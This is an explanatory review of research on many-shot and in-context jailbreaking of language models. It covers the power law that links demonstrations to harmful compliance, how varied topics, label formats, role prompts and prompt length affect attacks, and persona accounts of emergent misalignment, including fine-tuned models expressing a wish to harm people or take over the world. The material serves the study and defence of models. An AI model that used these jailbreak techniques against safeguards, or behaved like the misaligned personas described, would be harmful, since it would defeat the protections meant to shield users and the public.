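Arora and colleagues tested the idea that safety training lowers λ without changing the rest of the model's knowledge. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant. The tuned model gave unsafe behaviour a lower starting weight, but with enough examples the weight still rose to its maximum.

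Their experiments with small models trained on artificial data were less clear-cut. A little fine-tuning on samples of one desired behaviour mostly changed the starting weights. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected samples changed what the model had learned about each behaviour, and damaged the desired one. So safety training can probably change more than λ.

### Showing past failures to an attacking model

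Red teams also use examples of failure without showing them to the model under test. They give the examples to a second language model, which writes new tests.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, classified the replies. Gopher first wrote half a million questions without any examples, and 18,444 of them (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

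They then gave Gopher five of those questions at a time and had it write more. They picked the five at random, with a strong preference for questions that had drawn offensive replies. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the originals and were about as varied. These examples contained only questions, since the aim was to teach the attacking model what to ask.

Perez and colleagues compared this with two ways of retraining the attacking model. Fine-tuning it on the successful questions gave a similar rate of offensive replies but less variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each offensive reply it provoked, raised the rate above 40%. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well and training reinforced that question.

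A high success rate is a poor measure of a test-writing model, since thousands of variations on one question reveal little more than the first. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same objection to reinforcement learning. Showing the model examples found fewer failures per question than reinforcement learning, but the questions were more varied.

The automatic tests also complemented human ones. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them did not appear in an existing set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. But any such search misses offensive replies that the judge fails to recognize. The attacking model's biases also make some kinds of question rare, so a search that finds nothing is evidence only about the kinds of question it tried.

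Perez and colleagues also had the attacking model hold conversations with the chatbot. The more offensive replies the chatbot had already given, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive. Part of this is surely selection, because a conversation with several offensive replies probably has a more provocative questioner. But the same pattern would also be expected if a model treats its own earlier replies as examples to follow, and in that case an attacker would not need to invent the exchanges.

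## What happens when the examples number in the hundreds?

The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, limits how many examples an attacker can include. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By the time the post appeared in April 2024, some models could process a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

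Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used longer context windows to scale up the in-context attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They tested up to 256 demonstrations in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 270 tokens per demonstration. A 4,000-token window would have held only 14 or 15 of them.

### From five demonstrations to 256

The researchers tested the attack in three settings. In the first, the requests were for help with malicious projects, such as weapons and disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and an answer counted as harmful if a person with the trait would give it. In the third, the questions were harmless, but the assistant in the demonstrations answered each one with an insult.

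The main target was Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model. Five demonstrations had no effect on it, but 256 worked consistently in all three settings. On the personality questions and the insults, the model adopted the bad behaviour almost completely. On the malicious requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising at the longest prompts, and 205 demonstrations produced a 61% success rate on requests involving deception. A refusal classifier judged success, so some of the responses it counted may have had no useful content. This probably inflates the figures less than it would for role prompts, since Nikolić and colleagues later found that many-shot jailbreaking barely reduces a model's accuracy.

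Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all the models adopt the harmful answers, although Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many demonstrations the researchers could use. Part of the team repeated the attack on the HarmBench requests with separate code and got consistent results.

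Those models are now outdated, and Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing and added protections to its own systems. The success rates are therefore of little use for judging current models. The paper's more lasting contribution is a formula for how the risk of a harmful reply grows with the number of demonstrations.

### The power law

For n demonstrations, Anil and colleagues found that

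average of −ln P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is a negative log-probability, averaged over many requests. For each request, the researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, and reverse the sign. A probability of 100% gives 0, 61% gives 0.5, and 1.8% gives 4, so a lower value means the model is more likely to give the harmful answer. On the right side, C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches as the number of demonstrations grows.

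Log-probabilities can reveal a risk before anyone sees a failure. Suppose a few more demonstrations lower the negative log-probability of a harmful answer from 14 to 9, which raises its probability from about 1 in 1.2 million to about 1 in 8,100. A tester who sampled 100 replies before and after would almost certainly see no harmful answer either time, but could see from the log-probabilities that the risk had grown about 150-fold. The tester could also fit a curve to the log-probabilities from short prompts to estimate how long a prompt would have to be before failures became common.

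This method requires access to more than the text of a model's replies. Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models because those models did not provide the necessary probabilities.

The negative log-likelihood also reflects the probability of one exact answer, word for word. That is nearly sufficient for a yes-or-no question, but a set of instructions may run to hundreds of tokens, and even a model that complies fully is unlikely to pick exactly the same words. On the malicious requests, the measured values were in the hundreds, which corresponds to extremely small probabilities. A falling curve then shows that the model is moving towards that kind of answer, but it can't be converted directly into a success rate.

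### Intercept and exponent

Invented values make the formula easier to follow. Take C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and suppose the attacker wants to bring the average down to 0.5, a probability of about 61%. Rearranging the formula gives

n = (C / 0.5)^(1/α) = 8² = 64

| Demonstrations | Negative log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 16 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 60.7% |
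| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% |

Every fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the negative log-probability, so each new demonstration adds less than the one before. This is closer to Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which later examples add less, than to Wei and colleagues' theorem, in which every example multiplies the odds by at least a fixed factor.

When K is 0, the curve becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The intercept is the line's height at one demonstration, which depends on C, and the exponent α is its steepness. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is without any demonstrations, and the exponent as the speed at which the model learns from them. The intercept is an approximate measure, because the formula gives an infinite value when n is 0. They also fitted a "bounded" version that replaces n with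 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant, and gives a finite value when n is 0.

Changes to C and α have very different effects on the number of demonstrations needed. The last column assumes 270 tokens for each.

| Change | C | α | Demonstrations needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0.5 | 64 | 17,000 |
| C doubled | 8 | 0.5 | 256 | 69,000 |
| C halved | 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 4,300 |
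| α halved | 4 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 1,100,000 |
| α raised slightly | 4 | 0.6 | 32 | 8,600 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, which an attacker with a long enough window can supply. Halving α squares the number, which in this example is more than a million-token window can hold. So a developer who wants lasting protection needs to lower the exponent. Anil and colleagues found that further training raised the intercept but did not change the exponent, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training on examples of the attack flattened the curve substantially.

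### How far the curve can predict

Ackerman and Panickssery worked independently with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and found the same power-law relationship. They used it to project, from prompts of up to 48 demonstrations, that a version of the model they had trained to resist would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, on one set of harmful questions. They couldn't check the projection because that was about four times as much text as they could give the model.

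These forecasts depend on having the right formula, and a good fit is weak evidence that a formula is right. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to data from small models that they had trained on artificial text. With all the data, the four errors were between 0.027 and 0.028. When they fitted only the first 5% of each measured curve and predicted the rest, the error was 0.049 for their Bayesian formula, 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for a logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law. The bounded power law fitted the full data slightly better than the plain one but predicted much worse. A tester who extrapolates from eight demonstrations to hundreds should probably try several formulas and treat the spread between their predictions as part of the uncertainty.

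### What moves the curve

**Model size.** Anil and colleagues attacked several models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones learned faster from the demonstrations, so they had higher exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of harm. This would be expected if in-context learning drives the attack, because larger models are generally better at it. The higher exponents matter because, as the last row of the table above shows, an increase in α from 0.5 to 0.6 would halve the number of demonstrations needed.

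Larger models do not always learn faster from examples, though. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted results on two ordinary benchmarks, one about common misconceptions and one of school mathematics problems, with a formula in which size changes the level that the curve approaches but not the speed of learning. That formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. The claim that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster therefore rests on results from particular tasks, and the evidence comes from models that are now several generations old.

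**Subject matter.** An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge usually can't write correct examples of it, so it matters whether demonstrations on other subjects work. Anil and colleagues tested this with requests about deception. Demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked as well as ones that included it. They found the same pattern for most of the other categories they tested.

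This refines Wei and colleagues' finding that the examples need not match the request. A plausible explanation is that a long run of answers about one subject could come from an assistant that is lax only about that subject, whereas answers about many subjects are best explained by an assistant that refuses nothing. Anil and colleagues speculate that a sufficiently long and varied set of demonstrations could be a universal jailbreak, one that works for any request.

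**Format.** Changing the labels that mark who is speaking in several ways did not stop the attack in the insult setting, so a developer may not be able to block it by watching for those labels. The changes moved the intercept but hardly affected the exponent, and they made the attack somewhat more effective, perhaps because the model's safety training had not covered conversations in that form.

Measurements of the model's hidden states help explain why the labels matter so little. The researchers replaced the labels in ordinary conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Within the first few exchanges, the hidden states at those words came to resemble the ones at the usual labels. The model had inferred from the pattern which word stood for the user and which for the assistant.

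The insult setting may be a special case. When Ackerman and Panickssery forced the attack to use substitute labels, the slope for insults again did not change, but the slopes for all three of their sets of harmful questions became significantly flatter. Changing the format may therefore slow the learning of some behaviours but not others.

**Other attacks.** Adding a second jailbreak can reduce the number of demonstrations an attack needs. Anil and colleagues combined their demonstrations with a competing-objectives attack of the kind described in *Jailbroken*, which asks the model to begin its reply agreeably. On requests about regulated goods and services, the combination raised the probability of a harmful answer at every prompt length. The table above suggests how large the reduction could be, since halving C cuts the number of demonstrations from 64 to 16. A defence that only raises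 the intercept is also vulnerable, because a second attack can lower it again.

An optimised trigger greatly increased the probability of a harmful response when there were no demonstrations, but had much less effect in long prompts. The researchers suspect this is because the trigger works only at a certain position in the text, and each added demonstration moves it. They tested only this way of combining the two attacks, so a trigger tuned for long prompts might do better.

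### Ordinary learning follows the same curve

Anil and colleagues also measured how the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 learned from examples on six harmless tasks, including trivia, logical reasoning and common sense. The negative log-probability of the right answers again fell as a power law in the number of examples. They take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanisms as other in-context learning.

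Their simplified mathematical model suggests where such a law could come from. Suppose the language model condenses each demonstration into a vector, averages the n vectors, and uses that average to answer the final question. The average of n random vectors varies around its long-run value, and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Deviations in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation, which leaves

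expected success ≈ limit + c/n

where the limit is the success rate with endless demonstrations, and c is a constant that depends on how varied the demonstrations are and how sharply the model's answer responds to the average. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers found a second route to the same result. A model always pays some attention to the marker at the start of the prompt, and that share also shrinks roughly as 1/n as demonstrations accumulate.

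This argument makes a power law unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why the exponents the team measured differ between models of different sizes. The team left tests of these mechanisms to future work. Two processes can also produce similar curves through different mechanisms, and the near-identical fits that Arora and colleagues obtained show that a curve's shape is weak evidence of the mechanism behind it.

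*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that as harmful demonstrations accumulate, the model's hidden state for the final request drifts further from the region associated with refusal. The paper interprets this drift as something like a small amount of fine-tuning that happens while the model reads the prompt.

If harmful and harmless learning do rely on the same mechanism, a developer can't simply disable the harmful kind. A model that ignored patterns in its prompt would resist the attack, but it would also stop learning from a customer's sorted complaints or a translator's sample sentences. Anthropic calls limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it wanted a solution that let people keep using long inputs. Ideally, a developer would teach a model to learn from some examples and not others, which requires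 the model to judge what the examples are for.

### Later tests on small open-weight models

*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested many-shot jailbreaking on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released between May and December 2024. It also tested a refined attack that modifies the invented conversation and chooses its subjects to suit the request. The success rates below are for the 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. A request counted as a success if any of three attempts worked.

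| Model | No demonstrations | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | Best result with PANDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 3% | 32% | 45% | 42% | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 3% | 9% | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1% | 34% | 32% | 36% | 33% | 43% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 25% | 44% | 48% | 51% | – | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | 1% | 3% | – | – | 13% |

The gaps mark prompts that were too long for the model to handle without producing gibberish.

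More demonstrations did not always help. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain many-shot jailbreaking peaked at 64 demonstrations, and on GLM-4-9B nearly all the gain came from the first eight. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. Small models may not make good use of very long prompts, even when they can process them. Meta had also trained Llama 3.1 specifically against long-context attacks, and if that training focused on certain numbers of demonstrations, the model's resistance could be uneven. Both explanations are consistent with the original results, which came mostly from larger models tested before such training existed.

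The PANDAS column somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the team reported the most successful of several configurations for each model, and the table then picks the best number of demonstrations. Even so, the refined attack beat the plain one at every number of demonstrations on all five models. With 64 demonstrations on Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate from 45% to 74%, which shows that the content of the conversation matters as well as its length. The best mixture still drew on several subjects, in line with the earlier finding about diversity.

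Ma and colleagues also measured how much of Llama-3.1-8B's attention went from each demonstration in a 32-shot prompt to the earlier ones. The share rose until about the 24th demonstration and then levelled off, and their refinements increased it. That fits with diminishing returns from adding demonstrations, but it doesn't show that attention caused the compliance.

Measured success rates also depend heavily on the requests and the judge. With no demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B was already counted as failing on 26% of HarmBench requests, largely because a quarter of the benchmark's requests concern copyright and most models comply with those. On AdvBench, plain many-shot jailbreaking with 32 demonstrations had a 46% success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B when judged by phrase matching, but 9% when judged by Llama Guard 3. The model had often written something harmless and loosely related instead of refusing,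 which phrase matching counted as a success.

### Whether the length alone does some of the work

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that an attack's success depended more on the prompt's length than on its content. At the same length, many short demonstrations worked about as well as fewer long ones. The subject of the demonstrations made no consistent difference. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked as well as harmful ones or better, and meaningless filler often did too.

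The success rates first peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then declined, and rose again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues tested 50 clearly harmful requests, shuffled the order of the examples five times, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

Unlike the original attack, most of these tests opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models resisted until the prompt approached the maximum length. Demonstrations in the main data set averaged about 256 tokens, so the early peak came after only two to four of them. The role probably caused much of the effect at that point. The experiments are therefore better evidence about role prompts in long contexts than about demonstrations alone, and in-context learning may still work as Anil and colleagues describe.

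Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before its instruction tuning. Harmful demonstrations made that version more likely to comply, and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, the model resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to prompts full of harmless exchanges. Meta's training against many-shot jailbreaking may have protected the model against harmful examples without fixing a separate weakness to long prompts.

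The two teams also disagree about whether examples on varied subjects make the attack more effective. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage and suggest that their data might be the reason. They used public collections of harmful text, which may have been in the models' training data, while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model that had no safety training. If the attack works best with text the target model was not trained on, attackers who reuse public examples will do worse.

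Later work supports the idea that length alone can weaken safeguards. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a test in which safety instructions in the system prompt helped against jailbreaks in short contexts. The benefit shrank as the researchers added padding, and eventually the instructions did worse than no instructions.

The separate safety classifiers that companies run alongside their models have a similar weakness. According to *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe content they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, while their accuracy on safe content barely changed. Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the unsafe content. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text surrounded a single unsafe passage, but only from about 85% to about 67% when copies of the passage filled the same space. Classifiers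 should therefore catch a prompt made of hundreds of harmful demonstrations more easily than the padded prompts that Kim and colleagues tested, in which one harmful request followed a long stretch of innocent text.

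## What does a model learn from examples of compliance?

On the Llama models Kim and colleagues tested, harmless exchanges weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones. This result is odd if demonstrations work by showing a model how to treat harmful requests.

Examples of harmful compliance fit more than one pattern. The assistant might answer every request, or it might answer harmful requests in particular. The examples could also be evidence of what kind of character is speaking, such as a criminal or a reckless expert, and the model then continues to imitate that character.

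These possibilities predict different results. If a model learns a general rule of compliance, harmless demonstrations should also make it more likely to answer a harmful request. If it learns a rule about harmful requests, harmless demonstrations should make no difference, because the model answers harmless requests anyway. If it infers which character it is playing, ordinary helpful answers might suggest the ordinary assistant and strengthen refusals, while harmful answers on one subject might lead to bad behaviour on others.

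### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, combined demonstrations of harmful and harmless compliance in the same prompt and varied the proportions. They tested four open-weight models with 4 to 128 demonstrations on 1,404 harmful requests from HarmBench and two other benchmarks. They sent each request twice, with different demonstrations, for 2,808 replies per mixture. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones first.

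The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and the compliance rate is the share of replies that were not refusals, including non-answers. Llama-3.1-8B "complied" with 33.8% of the requests without any demonstrations, so these rates are not comparable with attack success rates from a judge that checks for harmful content.

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the total number of demonstrations matters. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the number of harmful demonstrations matters. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter, and harmless demonstrations can amplify or dilute the effect of harmful ones.

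To test the total-count hypothesis, they fixed the total and compared five mixtures, from all harmless to all harmful. If the hypothesis is right, the five compliance rates should differ only by chance. A chi-squared test uses the overall rate to calculate how many refusals and non-refusals to expect for each mixture, and adds up the discrepancies:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose each mixture gets 1,000 replies, and 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 are not refusals. The expected counts for each mixture are 200 non-refusals and 800 refusals, so χ² is 6.25. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 18% of the time. Doubling the differences raises χ² to 25, and chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 20,000 tests. Dai and Patel ran the test at six totals and rejected the hypothesis when the probability was below 0.05/6, or 0.83%.

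When the harmless demonstrations were ordinary chat exchanges, the total-count hypothesis failed at every total for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Their compliance rates generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B depends on which harmless demonstrations are used. With ordinary chat, the test rejected the hypothesis at four of the six totals. With harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests, the test rejected it at none of them. According to the paper, all four models distinguish between the two kinds of demonstration, but GPT-OSS-20B resisted demonstrations so well that there was little effect to attribute to either kind.

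### The effect of harmless demonstrations

Rejecting the total-count hypothesis does not settle whether harmless demonstrations do anything. Dai and Patel therefore fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of compliance:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

Here P is the probability of compliance, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations, and N_b is the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations make no difference, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. A negative β₂ means they weaken the attack, and a positive β₂ means they strengthen it. The last column below shows the effect of adding 32 harmless demonstrations, calculated from the fitted equation.

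| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | +12% |

On Llama, a compliance rate of 50% would fall to about 35%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rate of 10.3% would rise to only about 11.4%. The evidence for that increase is also weak, because its p-value of 0.011 comes from a method that treats all replies as independent, although the same requests recur in every condition.

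No single hypothesis fits all four models. OLMo behaves as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts, while Llama and Gemma show dilution. In one test on Llama with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. Neither a general rule of compliance nor a count of harmful examples would predict this drop.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, even when they have nothing to do with safety. A simpler explanation is also possible. In Anil and colleagues' simplified model of in-context learning, a language model averages its demonstrations, so harmless ones would weaken the effect of harmful ones even if the language model inferred nothing about the assistant's character.

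The dilution on Llama-3.1-8B seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that an equal mixture of harmful and harmless examples matched or beat all-harmful prompts. They concluded that models develop a general tendency to respond, which is close to the total-count hypothesis. But most of their prompts gave the model a secret role, and harmless exchanges might reinforce whichever character the prompt has already set up. Nobody has tested this by running prompts with and without a secret role on the same requests.

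### Where in training the difference appears

The developer of OLMo publishes versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless demonstrations stop having an effect. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check by a program.

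After supervised fine-tuning alone, β₂ was +0.09, so 32 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of answering a harmful request by about 38%. After preference optimisation it was −0.01 and no longer significant, and it stayed there after the final stage. The model with only supervised fine-tuning seems to have tied refusal to its general willingness to help, so a friendly conversation made it less likely to refuse.

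The abstract calls preference optimisation the critical stage. The change did happen during that stage, but the data don't separate the effect of the method from that of the training examples. The stages also come from a single model, and Llama and Gemma, which ended up with dilution instead, may not have followed the same path.

### Order and format

Harmful demonstrations had the most effect when they came just before the request. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, moving the harmful ones from the start of the prompt to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Putting them in the middle worked about as poorly as putting them first. On Gemma, 16 harmful demonstrations after 48 harmless ones gave 51.1% compliance, but the same demonstrations in other orders gave 22% to 32%, not far above the rate with no harmful demonstrations.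 Order had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

Dai and Patel also asked whether a model that copies the form of the demonstrations also copies their compliance. They began every demonstrated answer with the same phrase, either a neutral label or an offer to help, and checked how often the model's reply began with it.

Llama often copied the opening of the demonstrations even when it refused. When the demonstrations began with the neutral label, so did 86.9% of its refusals, and when they began with the offer to help, 51.5% did. *Jailbroken* argues that attacks that dictate an agreeable opening work because a refusal is then very unlikely to follow. Llama's replies show that a model can write such an opening and still refuse. Gemma copied the offer in only 0.1% of its refusals but in 52.1% of its non-refusals.

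Adding the offer to the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way it normally answers. Either way, learning the format is separate from learning to comply, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

### Demonstrations as evidence about a character

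The theorem on few examples treats a model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful part. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) extends the mixture to many personas, each with its own weight. A prompt changes these weights, and an example is evidence for a persona to the extent that the persona is more likely than the model as a whole to produce it.

They used this idea to choose examples. For each persona, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements that the persona would make, and scored every statement x by

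ln P_persona(x) − ln P_model(x)

Researchers put the three highest-scoring statements in the prompt and asked the original model whether it would say other things. Its score was the share of yes-or-no answers that matched the persona, averaged over 99 personas.

| What the prompt contained | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 65.5% | 50.1% |
| The persona's name | 53.9% | 50.0% |
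| A description of the persona | 74.9% | 50.4% |
| Three random examples | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| Three examples chosen by the score | 88.1% | 78.6% |

Ranking statements by likelihood alone, instead of by the difference, worked worse than choosing them at random. This supports the idea that examples work by distinguishing one persona from others. But half of the answers would match by chance, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than writing harmful instructions in character.

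The full formula from Bigelow and colleagues also has a term for pushing the model's hidden states towards a persona. With a push of strength m, the log odds of the persona's answer are

log odds = a·m + b + γ N^(1 − α)

where a measures how much each unit of the push adds, and the other symbols are as before. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

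N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1 − α))

These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the crossover points observed in Llama-3.1-8B.

A role prompt could act like the push on the hidden states, by favouring a character before the first example. With the invented values from before (a starting weight of 0.1%, γ = 2 and α = 0.5), the harmful weight passes one half after 12 examples. If a role raised the starting weight to 5%, three examples would be enough. However, Bigelow and colleagues did not test role prompts or harmful requests. They also fitted the formula to averages over many questions, and pushing the hidden states had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

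The order effects are a problem for the simplest Bayesian account because the formula above has no term for order. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner must reach the same conclusion whatever the order. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a related requirement, found that language models violated it, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A more flexible learner could allow for the speaker changing partway through a conversation, and should then give more weight to the latest turns.

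That flexibility is also a weakness, because the account can explain every result after the fact. If a safe and a harmful character would answer harmless requests in the same way, harmless demonstrations are not evidence for either, which fits the result on OLMo. If the harmful character would be less helpful or polite, they are evidence against it, which fits the results on Llama and Gemma. If the choice is between an assistant that answers everything and one that often refuses, they are evidence for the first, which fits the result on the early version of OLMo. A real test would have to specify the characters in advance.

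### From narrow examples to broad misbehaviour

If a model infers a character from examples, then examples of one kind of bad behaviour should lead to other kinds too. Researchers first saw this in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

Models trained on insecure code can become broadly misaligned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. A malicious character is more likely than a competent, ethical assistant to slip security holes into code. Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice when the user asks for it, and models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The paper also cites evidence that system prompts, examples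 and training all shift the same internal directions for traits such as "evil". The researchers are unsure how complete the explanation is, and they note that the tools for studying a model's internals may favour the features that fit it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that researchers rewarded for giving bad advice. In their written reasoning, these models mentioned personas other than ChatGPT, including the jailbreak persona DAN, on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

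*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Afonin and others reporting that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned, even without training. If that holds up, a demonstration attack could change much more than which requests a model answers.

Li and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment amounts to acquiring an evil persona. They trained models on narrow harmful data and found that the models misbehaved most on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, and misbehaved less as similarity fell. A general change of character should spread more evenly. In a separate comparison on four models, they used 2,000 chatbot prompts and had GPT-5.4 score the replies for evilness from 0 to 100. Models trained on insecure code averaged 27.7, compared with 49.9 for models with a system prompt telling them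 to be evil and 17.5 for models shown eight evil answers to open-ended questions.

The eight examples therefore affected replies to unrelated prompts, as we would expect if the model inferred a character from them. But the examples were openly evil, so they don't test whether narrow examples would also affect unrelated replies. Misbehaviour declined consistently with distance from the insecure-code data only in the trained models, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training and prompting work differently. But the prompted models had never seen that data. Measuring distance from the eight examples would be a fairer test of whether misbehaviour learned from a prompt also fades as the subject changes.

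## Which works better, a role or examples, and how do current models hold up?

Examples of compliance worked better than widely shared role prompts on a leading model of 2023, but a fictional scene worked better than examples on three small models in 2026. Neither kind of prompt has much effect on recent Claude models when the attacker uses the same wording for every request. These findings come from a handful of tests. Few researchers have tried both kinds of prompt on the same models with the same requests and judge, and each test that comes close has a flaw that affects the comparison.

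### Two tests on HarmBench

*HarmBench* can't show whether a role or examples work better, because its 18 launch attacks include role prompts but none that show the target model examples of compliance. Its "human jailbreaks" attack puts each request into DAN-like templates that people had shared online. Another attack, AutoDAN, starts from handcrafted jailbreak prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, using the probabilities that the target model assigns to its next tokens. *HarmBench* left out Shah and colleagues' persona modulation because the method didn't suit the benchmark's kind of request.

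Two other teams added demonstrations. Some members of Anil's team attacked Claude 2.0 with HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which come without extra context or copyrighted text. They built the demonstrations from other models' harmful answers, which the HarmBench team had published. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 31% of the time.

In HarmBench's published results for Claude 2.0, the best black-box attack was PAIR, which succeeded 2% of the time. PAIR uses an attacking model that keeps rewriting the request after reading the refusals. The human-written templates, a persuasion attack and the plain requests never succeeded.

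Anil and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge responses, while the published figures come from HarmBench's own classifier. The two judges agreed on 91% of about 200,000 responses. In 77% of the disagreements, the classifier labeled the response harmful and GPT-4 did not. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore probably faced the judge that was stricter about counting an attack as successful, so the choice of judge doesn't explain its lead.

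A bigger problem is that the templates were public, so Anthropic could have trained Claude to refuse them. Shah and colleagues' subject-specific personas often worked on Claude 2, though with milder questions and a different judge. The test on Claude 2.0 therefore shows only that demonstrations beat shared role prompts, not that they beat role prompts in general. HarmBench also warns that Anthropic's API included filters its team couldn't switch off, so a rate of 0% describes the model and its filters together.

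Combining the demonstrations with wording from HarmBench's other attacks raised the success rate from 31% to about 40%. Choosing demonstrations from the same category of harm as the request also helped, mostly when the prompt contained few demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues ran the in-context attack on seven models using HarmBench's official code and classifier, with as many demonstrations as fit in each model's context window. They took the results for the other attacks from the benchmark. None of those attacks was a plain role prompt, though AutoDAN was the closest to one.

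On the five models with AutoDAN results, the in-context attack succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, compared with 50.4% for AutoDAN (the paper prints 49.2%, but its five rates average 50.4%). The difference comes entirely from Llama-2-7B, where the in-context attack reached 50% and AutoDAN 1%. On the other four models, the averages are nearly the same, at 62.3% for the in-context attack and 62.8% for AutoDAN. AutoDAN needs access to the model's token probabilities and many rounds of search, while the in-context attack needs only one query.

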